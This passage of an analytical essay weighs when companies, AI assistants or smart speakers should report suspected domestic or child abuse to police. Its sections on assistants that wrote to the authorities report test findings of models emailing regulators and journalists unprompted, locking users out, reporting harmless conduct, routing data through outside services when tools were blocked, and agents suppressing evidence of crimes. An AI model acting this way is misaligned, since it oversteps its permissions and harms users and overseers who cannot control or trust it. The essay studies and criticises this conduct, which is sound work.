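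Companies' own figures on appeals suggest far fewer errors. The European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), on voluntary scanning in the EU, shows that users contested Meta's action on about 76,900 items in 2024 and that Meta restored about 1,800, just over 2%. Google restored 19 accounts after 216 complaints. But each company decides its own appeals, so this measure counts Google's action against Mark as correct. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, quotes the Commission as conceding that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He campaigns against the scanning, but the Commission also complains of missing and incomparable data in its own report.

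Finding abuse in conversations is likely to be harder than finding it in images. Many of the images that companies report are copies of pictures already in the database, so software can match them without judging anyone's circumstances. That precision is essential because the material is so rare. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027%. If it had used software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of items, the rate that worked well in the example above, it would have had about 9.6 million false alarms. A database of known sentences could not identify partner violence in the same way, because an abused woman and a woman who is only annoyed with her husband can type the same words.

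### When a report is better than a service referral

Even a correct suspicion doesn't settle whether to report, because a service referral might help the victim more. A simple rule can combine the chance of being wrong with the effects of being right. A report is better than a referral only if

p(bB − hH) − (1 − p)C − D > pR.

The left side is the expected value of a report, and the right side is that of a referral. The letters are defined below, with values assumed for Robin and Sam on a scale where 100 means ending the violence.

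| Letter | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the abuse is real | 0.6 |
| b | Chance that a report protects the victim | Varies below |
| h | Chance that a report makes things worse | Varies below |
| B | Size of the benefit if it protects | 100 |
| H | Size of the harm if it makes things worse | 100 |
| C | Harm to people wrongly reported | 20 |
| D | Harm, per report, from disclosures that others then withhold | 2 |
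| R | Value of a service referral to a real victim | 10 |

The probability of 0.6 comes from combining the two requests. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds of abuse are 1:199. Suppose a question like Sam's is ten times as common in homes with abuse as in other homes, and requests like Robin's are 30 times as common. Sam's question alone raises the probability to about 5%, and Robin's requests alone raise it to about 13%. Together they multiply the odds by 300, to 300:199, which is a probability of about 60%. This treats the two as independent evidence, which probably makes the estimate too high.

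The value of D is based on the assumption that 5,000 reports lead 1,000 other victims to keep quiet, and that each of those victims misses a referral worth 10.

Studies of what happened to victims after reports had such different results that the table below uses several values for b and h. The first row is close to the more favourable studies, the last is close to the American hotline survey, and the middle row is between them.

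| Assumed effect of a report | b | h | Value of a report to Sam | Value of a referral | Better choice | Lowest p at which a report would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.60 | 0.15 | 17 | 6 | Report | 40% |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.30 | −4 | 6 | Referral | None |
| Unfavourable | 0.20 | 0.60 | −34 | 6 | Referral | None |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.6 × (60 − 15) − 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 17.

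The harm that a report might do to Sam decides the result. If b stays at 0.60, the report stops being the better choice once h rises above about a third. In the mixed case, the referral would be better even with certainty (p = 1), since it would be worth 10 and the report 8. Setting C to zero wouldn't change the choice either. A better detector therefore doesn't address the fear that the police will make things worse.

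Accuracy determines whether a report is better than a referral only if reports usually help. With the values in the favourable row and the one million users, where 18% of flags are correct, the average report would be worth about −10 and the referral about 2. The report would be worse because of the harm to wrongly reported people. If 82% of flags were correct, the report would be worth about 31 and the referral about 8.

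An emergency changes several of the values. If Sam types that Robin is breaking down the bedroom door, a hotline can do little, so R might fall to 2. A police visit can hardly provoke an attack that has already begun, so b might be 0.7 and h only 0.1. A report would then be the better choice whenever p is above about 28%. A small child can't use a hotline number either. If R is therefore set to zero in the mixed case, a report would be the better choice when p is above 73%, whereas in the mixed case with Sam it never would be.

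If a company sends only 100 reports and the publicity still silences 1,000 victims, D rises from 2 to 100, and no report in the table is worth making. But once everybody knows about the policy, one more report may frighten hardly anyone else. D therefore matters most when a company is deciding whether to have a reporting policy, and much less when an employee is reviewing one conversation.

Some people will object that the rule adds up harms to different people as though they were interchangeable. There is no obvious way to weigh Mark's lost photographs against a prevented beating, and someone who sets C at 5 or 50 isn't making a mathematical error. The rule also gives no separate weight to Sam's right to decide, so anyone who values that right for its own sake should require a wider margin before reporting against Sam's wishes.

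The rule also assumes that a referral does no harm, which isn't true if Robin reads the chat history. In that case R could be negative, and the assistant should ask whether it is safe to show a phone number before doing so. A referral isn't always the best alternative to a report. If Sam would accept help with calling the police, the value of that help should replace R, which raises the threshold for reporting without Sam's agreement.

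Finally, p has to be the probability that the report names the right abuser. Robin may be tracking Sam's movements out of fear, as the first section suggested. If the probability of violence in the home is 60% but Robin is the victim in a quarter of those cases, the probability that Sam is the victim is only 45%. That is still above the 40% threshold in the favourable row. But the rule assigns every mistaken report a harm of 20, as if there were no abuse. If Sam is the violent one, a report that sends the police to Robin as the suspect could do Robin far more harm than that.

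## When the AI system itself decides to report

An AI system that reports suspected abuse on its own has no colleague who might notice that it is about to name the wrong person. A kitchen speaker could call the police after hearing a fight, and an assistant that manages someone's email could report a message about a beating. Engineers have built only prototypes of such a speaker, but assistants that can send email are already in ordinary use, and in tests some have written to the authorities without being asked.

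### What a speaker could hear

By 2021 about a third of American households had at least one smart speaker, usually in a living room or kitchen, and next most often in the main bedroom. A team at the University of Missouri described a system in 2018 that listens for screams, gunshots, explosions and breaking glass and informs the police, even if the residents are out or asleep. Another group built a prototype in 2022 and argued that microphones would detect domestic violence more reliably than thermal sensors or radar. A Google patent describes a home that infers its occupants' emotions from crying, laughter, raised voices and body temperature.

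Critics of such devices have listed what a device might detect, roughly from the easiest to the most speculative. The table shortens their list and gives the responses they consider plausible.

| What the device listens for | How it might recognise it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A call for help | A spoken command, perhaps a phrase only the victim knows | Place the call |
| An assault in progress | Screams, thumps, crashes, gunshots | Call the police |
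| A threat of violence | The words themselves | Call the police, or keep a recording that the threatened person can send later |
| Emotional abuse or coercive control | Patterns of speech over weeks | Offer information, and let the victim choose in advance what else the device does |
| Risk of future violence | Heavy drinking, money trouble, or sounds that nobody has yet linked to violence | Warn the person at risk |

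Everything in the table except the call for help requires the device to interpret audio. Software would need recordings of assaults to learn what they sound like. Developers could find such recordings by matching stored audio with police records, but many victims never call the police, so the recordings would come mostly from cases where the victim did.

Because the device is always listening, even rare mistakes would add up to many false reports. If each speaker mistook a film or a furious argument for an assault once in ten years, ten million speakers would send the police to about a million homes a year.

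Even when an AI system is right to call the police, it's unclear whether it should announce the call. An attacker who hears that the police are coming may stop, or he may become more violent, as the man in New Mexico did when he saw the caller ID. If the system calls silently, the victim doesn't know that help is coming and can't plan around it.

### Building the device and using it

The same critics call the idea "embracing 'Big Sister'", because a corporation would watch over women to care for them. They think nobody should build it, partly because of who would control it. Men tend to buy and set up smart speakers, and abusers already use them to spy on their partners, so the device would help least the women who need it most. A manufacturer could make assault detection impossible to switch off, or give everyone in the household private settings in an app. These changes would help somewhat,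 but Robin could still unplug the speaker, and if Robin checks Sam's phone every evening, Robin will soon see Sam's settings.

Advertising the speaker as protection would also bring more microphones into violent homes. The device has to analyse sound continuously to detect an assault, and marketers, employers and the police may find other uses for what it collects.

The critics also worry about which homes the police would visit and how they would treat the people there. Police have more often mistaken the victim for the perpetrator when she is a First Nations woman, has a disability or belongs to a cultural or linguistic minority. Child protection agencies remove children from First Nations and disabled mothers at higher rates. An arrest can also lead to a death in custody. The critics acknowledge that these objections apply to any policy that relies on the police, but a speaker that reports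 abuse by itself would bring them to homes where nobody had decided that calling them was worth the risk.

The critics' remaining objections concern how the device would change the way people think about partner violence. A government might promote speakers when it should be paying for housing that lets a woman leave. People might ask a victim why she hadn't installed the device. They might also come to think that a woman can't judge her own situation without a computer, when she may have been telling people about it for years. None of this has to happen, and a government could fund both speakers and shelters. The critics claim only that there is a strong initial case against developing the device.

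Their view changes once a working device exists. A woman who switches it on is joining surveillance that already exists, and the device might save her life. They think the manufacturer would then have a moral duty to make it call the police about an assault in progress, since otherwise the company would know that a man is beating his partner and do nothing. The company would also face public fury if its speaker detected a killing and didn't report it. They therefore think opponents should campaign before anyone builds the device, because arguing against reporting will be very hard afterwards.

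The duty would also be hard to limit. If a smart speaker must report assaults, it might also have to report a 90% risk of one, or any above-average risk. Reports about future violence are much harder to check, because no violence occurs whether the report prevented it or was a false alarm. The critics expect that manufacturers would have to maintain a device that users hate for its mistakes, and suspect that some manufacturers will side with them for this reason.

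The distinction between developing and using the technology is persuasive when the user is an individual woman, but less so when it is a company. If Amazon turned on assault detection in millions of homes, that one decision would create much of the surveillance that the critics fear. The advice to stop development may also come too late. General-purpose audio models could learn to recognise a scream without anyone trying to build a violence detector, and Amazon already sells a service that listens for breaking glass. Campaigners would probably do better to oppose continuous listening and automatic police calls than to oppose the ability to recognise violence.

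### Software that weighs several parties' rules

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a way for a device to decide whether to report. The device would hold rules from several parties and work out which arguments survive when they conflict. In the paper's example, possessing marijuana is illegal, and a smart home detects some in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

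The parties are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and each rule is linked to the values it serves. The parents' rules are that they should be told about bad behaviour and that, once they have been told, the police should not be involved. The manufacturer's rule is to treat customers well, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it. The legal system's rule is to report illegal behaviour to the police. The teenager can argue that medical use isn't illegal, but the house has observed that the use is recreational, which defeats the argument.

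Two consistent positions remain. The legal system favours calling the police, while the parents and the manufacturer oppose it. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of values, with legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, benefit to consumers and health. Under one of their methods of comparison, a position wins if, for each value on the other side, it serves some value that ranks at least as high. Calling the police wins because it serves legality, the highest-ranked value. If privacy ranked above legality, the position against calling the police would win under the same method. Under their other method, the original ranking produces a tie.

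Unlike most AI systems, the software can explain its decision by listing the arguments and showing which ones defeated which. But whoever sets the ranking largely determines the decision in advance. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) illustrates this by applying several moral theories to the marijuana case and showing that the recommended action depends on the theory. The Kantian version requires a call to the police, because nobody could want a world in which people report crimes only when it suits them. The utilitarian version treats the parents' ability to deter the teenager without the police as a reason to tell them.

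*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the design first tries to resolve a conflict from the arguments, then from the parties' combined rules, and decides whose view takes precedence only as a last resort. That is sensible when the parties are acting in good faith, but in a violent home one of them may be the abuser. The parents' rule that the police should stay out once the parents know is reasonable for marijuana, but a violent father would choose the same rule. If Robin and Sam count as one party called "the family", the system could mistake Robin's interest in secrecy for Sam's. Treating Sam as a separate party would help, but Sam would have to state any preferences on a device that Robin may control.

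### Whether a speaker could have a duty to report

Zenor concludes that an ordinary commercial assistant in the United States would have no duty to report abuse, except possibly where the law requires everyone to report it. There, a court would more likely hold the company responsible than the device. But an AI system certified to counsel people might owe its users confidentiality and have to report dangers as a human counsellor does. Zenor thinks such a system should come from a health-care facility and not be on general sale.

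A company could also create a duty for itself through its terms of service, or face a negligence claim if a court decided that it owed users a duty of care and could have foreseen the injury. Zenor expects that some companies may make their devices report to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. That would be a poor reason for calling the police, since a missed case could seriously harm the company, while most of the harm from mistaken calls would fall on the victim.

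Zenor considers it most practical to let users opt in to reporting, and says companies should tell people about it clearly. But in a shared home, the person who makes that choice may be the one who would be reported. If Robin set up the speaker, Robin is unlikely to turn the feature on. Zenor also argues that a report need not invade anyone's privacy, because people who knowingly bring such a device into their home accept the risk. But Sam may never have agreed to that risk, and a child certainly hasn't.

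American police generally need a warrant or probable cause to get a technology company's data, but Zenor suggests that a report a device sends by itself might not count as a search. Officers who reasonably believe that someone inside is injured can also enter without a warrant and use evidence in plain view, such as drugs, so a call meant to protect Sam could lead to the police charging Sam.

Zenor's gentler proposal is to have the device warn the possible victim before it reports anything. It could also tell people when technology in their home is tracking them. In the case of Robin and Sam, the assistant might tell Sam that it has been keeping a log of when Sam leaves the house. Sam may need this information more than a police visit, and can then decide what to do. But if the assistant gives the warning aloud, Robin might hear it too.

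### Assistants that wrote to the authorities

In May 2025 the American AI company Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers put the model in situations where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "act boldly". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

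In one test, the model managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. The user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed two American health authorities and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and ProPublica, a news organisation. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with normal procedures.

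Anthropic wrote that such intervention is perhaps appropriate in principle, but may go wrong if the model has incomplete or misleading information. Elsewhere Anthropic said the behaviour had appeared only in tests that gave the model extensive access to tools and unusual instructions to take initiative. But according to the system card, subtler instructions also produced similar, somewhat milder actions. The company used software to search 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases with Claude Opus 4, 45 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 with Claude Sonnet 4. All four models took such actions, but the figures include actions other than reports, so they don't measure how often each model contacted an outsider.

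Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) studied such reports more systematically. Petri is a testing tool in which one AI model invents a situation, talks to the model being tested and supplies fake tools, and another model scores the result. For the whistleblowing tests, the researchers placed models from several companies in fictional organisations, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid signs of wrongdoing deep in the files. They gave the models ordinary goals, such as protecting patients' wellbeing, and avoided telling them to act boldly.

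The models reported more often when they worked autonomously than when they worked as assistants. As assistants, they usually told the user what they had found. The models were more likely to go outside the organisation if its leaders were clearly involved, and otherwise tended to raise the matter internally. The seriousness of the wrongdoing also had an effect.

Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless. In one scenario, a company was putting clean water into the ocean. The water was safe according to the documents, but the staff wanted to keep the practice "under wraps" because it might look bad. In another, the supposed scandal was sugar in candy. The models reported less often in harmless cases than in cases of real wrongdoing, but their reports suggest that they were partly reacting to story elements such as secret documents and nervous executives, and partly playing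 the role that seemed to fit such a story.

The tests could produce the behaviour they were meant to measure. Early on, the testing model sometimes produced leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know. The test then measured whether the other model followed hints, a problem Anthropic only partly solved. The researchers also counted only the most blatant attempts, so their rates exclude milder ones.

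### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, confirms that the behaviour persisted, but Anthropic saw it only when the model was inside an organisation that was deliberately hiding serious harm. The company called the behaviour unintended and advised against giving such models both powerful tools and information that a reasonable person could see as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

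The same card describes a few cases in which the model risked revealing confidential information by accident, usually by sending data through an outside service when a tool was blocked. In a joint test by Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government-backed AI safety institutes, none of three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents that finished their task often looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong recipient. An agent might expose Sam without intending to report anything, for example by including a message about a shelter in a summary that goes to Robin.

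Models can also fail by concealing crimes. In a different simulation, researchers told agents based on 16 models to maximise a company's profit, and in most cases the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime. A model that sometimes reports harmless conduct and sometimes hides a violent crime has no consistent policy for people to rely on.

### From the office to the home

These tests mostly concern corporate misconduct, so they can't show how often an AI system would report partner violence on its own initiative. Some of the findings would still matter in cases of domestic violence.

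Assistants usually told the user about the wrongdoing. In an office this is often the best response, because the user may be an honest employee who knows whom to approach. But at home the user may be Robin, and an assistant that says "I noticed signs that Sam may be in danger" would be warning the abuser. It might do so because its developers had trained it not to contact outsiders.

Complicit leaders could also have a different effect in a household. If the suspected abuser set up the assistant, the model may treat this as a case where the leadership is guilty and only an outsider can help. Models in the tests were most ready to contact outsiders in such cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether they respond to Robin as they do to a corrupt executive, and it would be worth finding out before giving a household assistant an unrestricted email account.

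The harmless cases are the most worrying ones for couples. People keep secrets at home for many reasons, including surprise parties, illnesses, debts and plans to leave. Robin's request for a log and Sam's question at one in the morning resemble the start of a thriller, and a model that responds to the conventions of a story may treat them as stronger evidence than they are. The models in the tests at least had documents stating that the water was clean, but hardly any couple has written evidence that nothing is wrong.

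### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have responded with rules that discourage unilateral reports. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to describe the values and conduct it wants from its models, and to train them. The document tells Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as ruled out for now. It accepts that, in principle, a model might report severe misconduct to a suitable outsider after exhausting other options. But it says that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has not built the institutions to handle such reports. It admits that this rule may require Claude to do less than an exemplary human professional would.

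Claude can still object, refuse to help, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has approved. It should also point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. In Sam's case, Claude may urge a call to the police but shouldn't make one behind Sam's back.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, also tells them not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality. The two companies therefore agree on the main point, although OpenAI itself may report a user to the police after human review.

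The rules can leave a victim in danger. Suppose a parent dictates a message to an assistant that makes clear that a child is locked in a room without food. A neighbour who read the message would call the police, and most people would think badly of him if he didn't. A model that follows its developer's rules would refuse to help, urge the parent to let the child out and perhaps give an emergency number, but the child might stay in the room. The best defence of the rules is that a model can't yet be trusted to tell this case from a novelist's draft, and that the company can review the conversation. The second reason fails if nobody at the company is monitoring conversations.

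### The case for letting AI systems blow the whistle

The best arguments for AI whistleblowing come from people who want it under strict conditions. *Whistleblowing and the machine*, a position paper by Slavkovik, van der Torre and others, starts from the idea that an agent sometimes has to break a rule to serve its purpose. AI systems learn a great deal about the companies that make and deploy them, much of it hidden from users and regulators. An agent that must always keep secrets protects those companies when they break the law, so the paper argues that agents should sometimes have a duty to pass on evidence of severe wrongdoing.

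The agent must use an approved channel, have privileged access to the information, and make a serious, coherent allegation that no highly reliable evidence contradicts. It normally has to start with the company's compliance staff, and can go on to an independent auditor and then a regulator if they fail to act. It can skip the compliance staff only in urgent cases. Investigators then protect the agent's identity and check the claim. A disclosure outside these rules is unauthorised and leads to a sanction. Claude Opus 4's email to a news organisation would almost certainly not meet these conditions, since the paper expressly rejects "freestyle-emails".

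*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes a related case for AI systems that work inside AI companies. As these systems take over research, employees may no longer understand the details well enough to notice theft or broken safety rules. Human whistleblowers also risk their careers. In the essay's main example, an agent finds that an outside account has access to unreleased models, and traces the change to its own user, who has also switched off the alerts. It reports the evidence internally without telling the user, because that would warn the thief.

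The essay also describes when an agent should stay quiet. If someone deletes three safety tests with the comment "remove flaky tests", the agent should check who approved the change and whether better tests replaced the old ones before it accuses anyone. The essay acknowledges that agents could overwhelm reviewers with false reports, and that people could plant evidence to ruin a colleague. It also warns that an agent needs a private workspace to hide its reasoning from a suspect, and that a misaligned agent could use that workspace to plan something more harmful.

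Neither text proposes that an assistant report its users for abuse at home. For simplicity, the position paper assumes that something like doctor-patient confidentiality applies, and it treats disclosures about a user as possible exceptions. It also favours very strong privacy in the home. Still, someone might use its conditions to justify such a report, so it is worth checking whether a household could meet them.

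The first difficulty is getting evidence. The agent that found the deleted tests could consult approvals and records that other people had made for their own purposes. Sam and Robin leave few such records. The assistant could search Robin's messages or listen more closely to their conversations, but then it would be surveilling both partners to investigate one partner's surveillance. It could ask Sam, if it knew Sam was alone. A coherence test wouldn't help much, because a frightened person with a false belief can tell a coherent story.

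A household also has no compliance department. Telling Robin could provoke violence, and telling Sam is different from raising a concern with management. A manager's refusal to act on a report of fraud may be part of the wrongdoing, and it is a reason to go to the regulator. But when Sam asks the assistant not to call the police, that is a decision by the person with the most to lose, and the assistant can't treat it as a failed attempt to report internally. A small child's refusal carries less weight, so the comparison with whistleblowing is closer in that case.

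Finding a suitable recipient may be the easiest condition to meet, at least when the suspected victim is a child, since child protection agencies already run hotlines that screen reports. But an assistant could tell the screener much less than a teacher could. It could also tell emergency operators little, and if they call the home for more information, the abuser may answer. The position paper requires hiding the reporter's identity, which is hardly possible when only two people live with the smart speaker. An abuser could also exploit a device that calls the police by playing a recording of screams or typing a confession on Sam's account.

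AI whistleblowing does suit the household when it concerns a fault in the company's software. Suppose Sam turns off location sharing, but a fault keeps sending Sam's location to Robin. The assistant has the logs and can tell the company's engineers and privacy staff, and an auditor or regulator can take over if they ignore the warning. The position paper gives a similar example, in which software keeps collecting data after the user has refused consent. Sam would have good reason to want such a report, which would protect Sam without accusing Robin of anything.

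The strongest case for reporting violence unilaterally is an assault that the device can clearly hear, because it is urgent enough to skip the earlier stages and the police could interrupt it. Even then, the device could first connect to a trained person who listens for a few seconds and decides whether to send someone. That person would screen out films and furious arguments that the device mistook for an assault, and the AI system would no longer be deciding alone.

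## When the company behind the AI system reports, and what the law requires

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees read a flagged conversation before the company reports it to the police. This avoids the main danger of an AI system reporting on its own, but the employees still need a threshold for when a conversation is serious enough to report. American law rarely provides one, so the companies set their own. They have mostly had shootings and other public attacks in mind, and their thresholds are less well suited to violence at home.

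### From a flag to the police

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026. Software first checks users' writing and behavior for signs of danger or rule-breaking. Some tools sort messages into categories, and others compare uploads with known images or look for listed terms.

Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They decide whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether the user might commit violence. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a closer review. Most action against violent users ends with a ban, which the user can appeal.

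Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the company sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, it notifies the police. The user does not need to have named a target, a weapon and a time, because people can plan violence without typing out every detail.

Banning an abuser can endanger a victim even if the company reports nothing. If OpenAI closed Robin's account over threats against Sam, Robin would realise that someone had read them, perhaps before anyone had spoken to Sam. If the two shared the account, Sam would also lose any help the assistant had been giving. A company should therefore consider who else is in the home when it bans an abuser, though it usually has little information about them.

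### Why a victim's account rarely qualifies

Suppose Robin types, "I'm going to kill Sam when Sam gets home tonight," and Sam types, "Robin choked me again last night." Both messages suggest Sam is in serious danger, but only Robin's clearly meets OpenAI's threshold.

The reviewers want to know what the user might do, and Sam isn't planning to do anything. The threshold also refers to harm to others, but Sam is the one in danger. Robin's message gives a time, so the risk is clearly imminent. Abuse that has gone on for years may be almost certain to continue, but Sam can't say whether Robin will attack tonight or in three weeks.

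The evidence also differs. Robin's message is direct evidence of what Robin intends, though the threat may be empty. Sam's message is one person's account of another, and the reviewer can't ask Robin about it. The company probably also has an email address or payment details for a user who makes a threat, but it may know only the first name of a user's partner.

Victims are more likely to be referred to support services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired the startup ThroughLine to direct users to crisis support when software flags them as at risk of domestic violence, self-harm or an eating disorder, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

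This division mostly makes sense for adults. Reports made without a victim's consent have often gone badly, and keeping Sam's disclosures out of police reports lets Sam decide whether to go to the police. The division is harder to defend when a child describes being beaten, because a child may be unable to use a referral.

The threshold also excludes most of what abusers do. Robin's actual requests, to forward Sam's messages and log when Sam left the house, don't mention violence. A man can control his partner's money, movements and friendships for years without typing a threat. Company reports will therefore mainly catch abusers who tell a chatbot that they want to kill or seriously injure someone.

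### A report that concerned a former partner

OpenAI made such a report about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst. bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying the German newspaper *Bild*, reports that his 21-year-old girlfriend in Florida had broken up with him by phone because she feared his reaction. According to the site, he discussed her habits and favourite places with ChatGPT, then described in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill her.

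OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave Zhou eight years' probation, barred him from contacting his former girlfriend or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

This is probably the most favourable kind of case for a company report. Zhou made the threats himself, had a particular woman in mind, and knew where she liked to go. She had already left him, so a police visit would not leave her alone in a flat with him that night. The evidence was in his own messages, so he had no obvious reason to think she had reported him.

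The FBI could also refer the case to investigators where she lived, and the court's orders lasted well beyond the first visit. Most victims who still live with an abuser lack these advantages. The case therefore supports reporting explicit plans to kill a partner, but it offers little guidance on whether to report Sam's injury. It also can't show whether Zhou would have attacked her if nobody had intervened.

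### A report that OpenAI did not make

OpenAI's best-known decision not to report a user preceded a mass shooting. In June 2025 its software repeatedly flagged the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days, and some employees wanted to alert the police, according to Mint, citing an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned her account.

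On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, alleging among other things that OpenAI was negligent and aided the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its procedures and would report the same account today.

OpenAI staff had already been arguing about when to report cases to the police. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to review roughly ten cases and agree on criteria for reporting. The investigators wanted to go to the police much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, which was reportedly also Altman's view. OpenAI said it was concerned that excessive reporting could harm people, for example by distressing a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced.

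In one case, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his school. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun, and ChatGPT played along and suggested where to enter. OpenAI did not report him. As far as its employees know, he hasn't attacked anyone.

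The decision not to report looks obviously wrong in the Tumbler Ridge case, but a similar decision in the Texas case looks harmless so far. Reviewers can't know which kind of case they have. The risk of a mistaken report is easier to accept when the danger is a school shooting, because reporting may save many lives and a mistake means the police frighten one family. With partner violence, a badly handled police visit may harm the person the report was meant to protect.

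The Texas case also suggests that a company can do a good deal before anyone considers calling the police, such as stopping its chatbot from helping to plan the attack. Similarly, refusing to track Sam for Robin protects Sam a little whether or not anyone reports Robin.

### Two reports by Anthropic

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. In one case, on a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a local news site that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by September 4.

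The second user, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

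Neither case involved abuse at home, and both targets were unusually able to protect themselves. Anthropic could warn its own chief executive, and the sheriff's office has armed officers. A woman whose husband threatens to kill her has neither advantage, and the company may not know her name.

In the San Francisco case, nearly four days passed between the message and the call. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the delay, and nobody outside the company knows when an employee first read the message. But a delay like that would also matter more in a home. If Robin threatens to kill Sam that evening, a report days later would come too late. Company review can't replace an emergency call, though it can uncover a plan that takes days or weeks to carry out.

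Whether or not the Florida woman's explanation is true, people do use chatbots as diaries, and this creates a different problem for victims. Someone who has just been beaten may write, "If he touches me again, I'll stab him," and software that looks for violent users could flag her as the attacker. A reviewer who reads the earlier messages may realise what is happening, but if she hasn't described the beatings, the only explicit threat in the conversation is hers. A procedure designed to find dangerous users might therefore be more likely to report her as a suspect than as a victim.

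### From a few dozen reports a year to hundreds

At the time of the 2025 meeting, OpenAI reported about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) cites a figure the company published on October 30: more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the earlier total was 30 a year, the quarterly rate has risen more than 25-fold.

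The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed people, the newer one comes from the company, and the two may count different things. OpenAI probably lowered its threshold for reporting after Tumbler Ridge. It may also have gained users, improved its detection or seen more threats.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the additional reports did any good. The company linked to two news stories as examples of useful reports, but it has not published how many reports led to a police visit, an arrest or nothing, or how many concerned a partner or child. It also gave no breakdown by place and no figure for an earlier quarter.

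OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The company promises to include anonymised examples and relevant data. For abuse at home, the most useful figures would be how many reports concerned a current or former partner, how often the police contacted the person in danger, and how often that person was safer some months later. OpenAI would need help from the police or victims' services, since neither has to tell it what happened.

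At more than 200 reports a quarter, OpenAI would make more than 800 a year, which is few for a service of ChatGPT's size. The publicity might still do more harm than the reports themselves. If news of 800 reports led 1,000 victims to miss a referral worth 10 points each, the loss would be 12.5 points per report under the earlier rule for comparing a report with a service referral. In the most favourable scenario for Robin and Sam, a report would then be worth 6.5 points and a referral 6, so the large advantage of reporting would almost disappear.

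OpenAI is also adding automated responses that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. This could keep a chatbot from reinforcing an abuser's obsession, but it could also cut off a woman who writes every night about what her husband did to her, unless the software can distinguish victims from people who dwell on committing violence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has not defined the warning signs.

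### The one firm American duty

American companies must report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse that receives the automated image reports discussed earlier. The federal law covers sexual images of children and, since 2024, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. It applies once a company knows of an apparent offence, and it doesn't require the company to search for one.

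OpenAI makes far more of these reports than reports to the police about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the clearinghouse for January to June 2026, about 69% more than the 75,027 OpenAI gave for the same months of 2025.

These figures count reports, not children or offenders. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and its totals include the supplementary reports it sends in the worst cases, such as continuing sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, the reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, about one per report. This suggests that most reports concerned a particular image or video, though some may have contained several files and others none.

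The duty works fairly well for images because the file itself is usually the evidence, and possessing it is illegal whatever the user intended. A message such as "my stepfather gets angry and then it hurts" is not illegal, and someone has to find out what it means. Every American state has agencies that could do this, but no national body receives and sorts suspicions of ordinary child abuse from technology companies. No such body exists for partner violence either, and in many cases no agency could act without the victim's cooperation.

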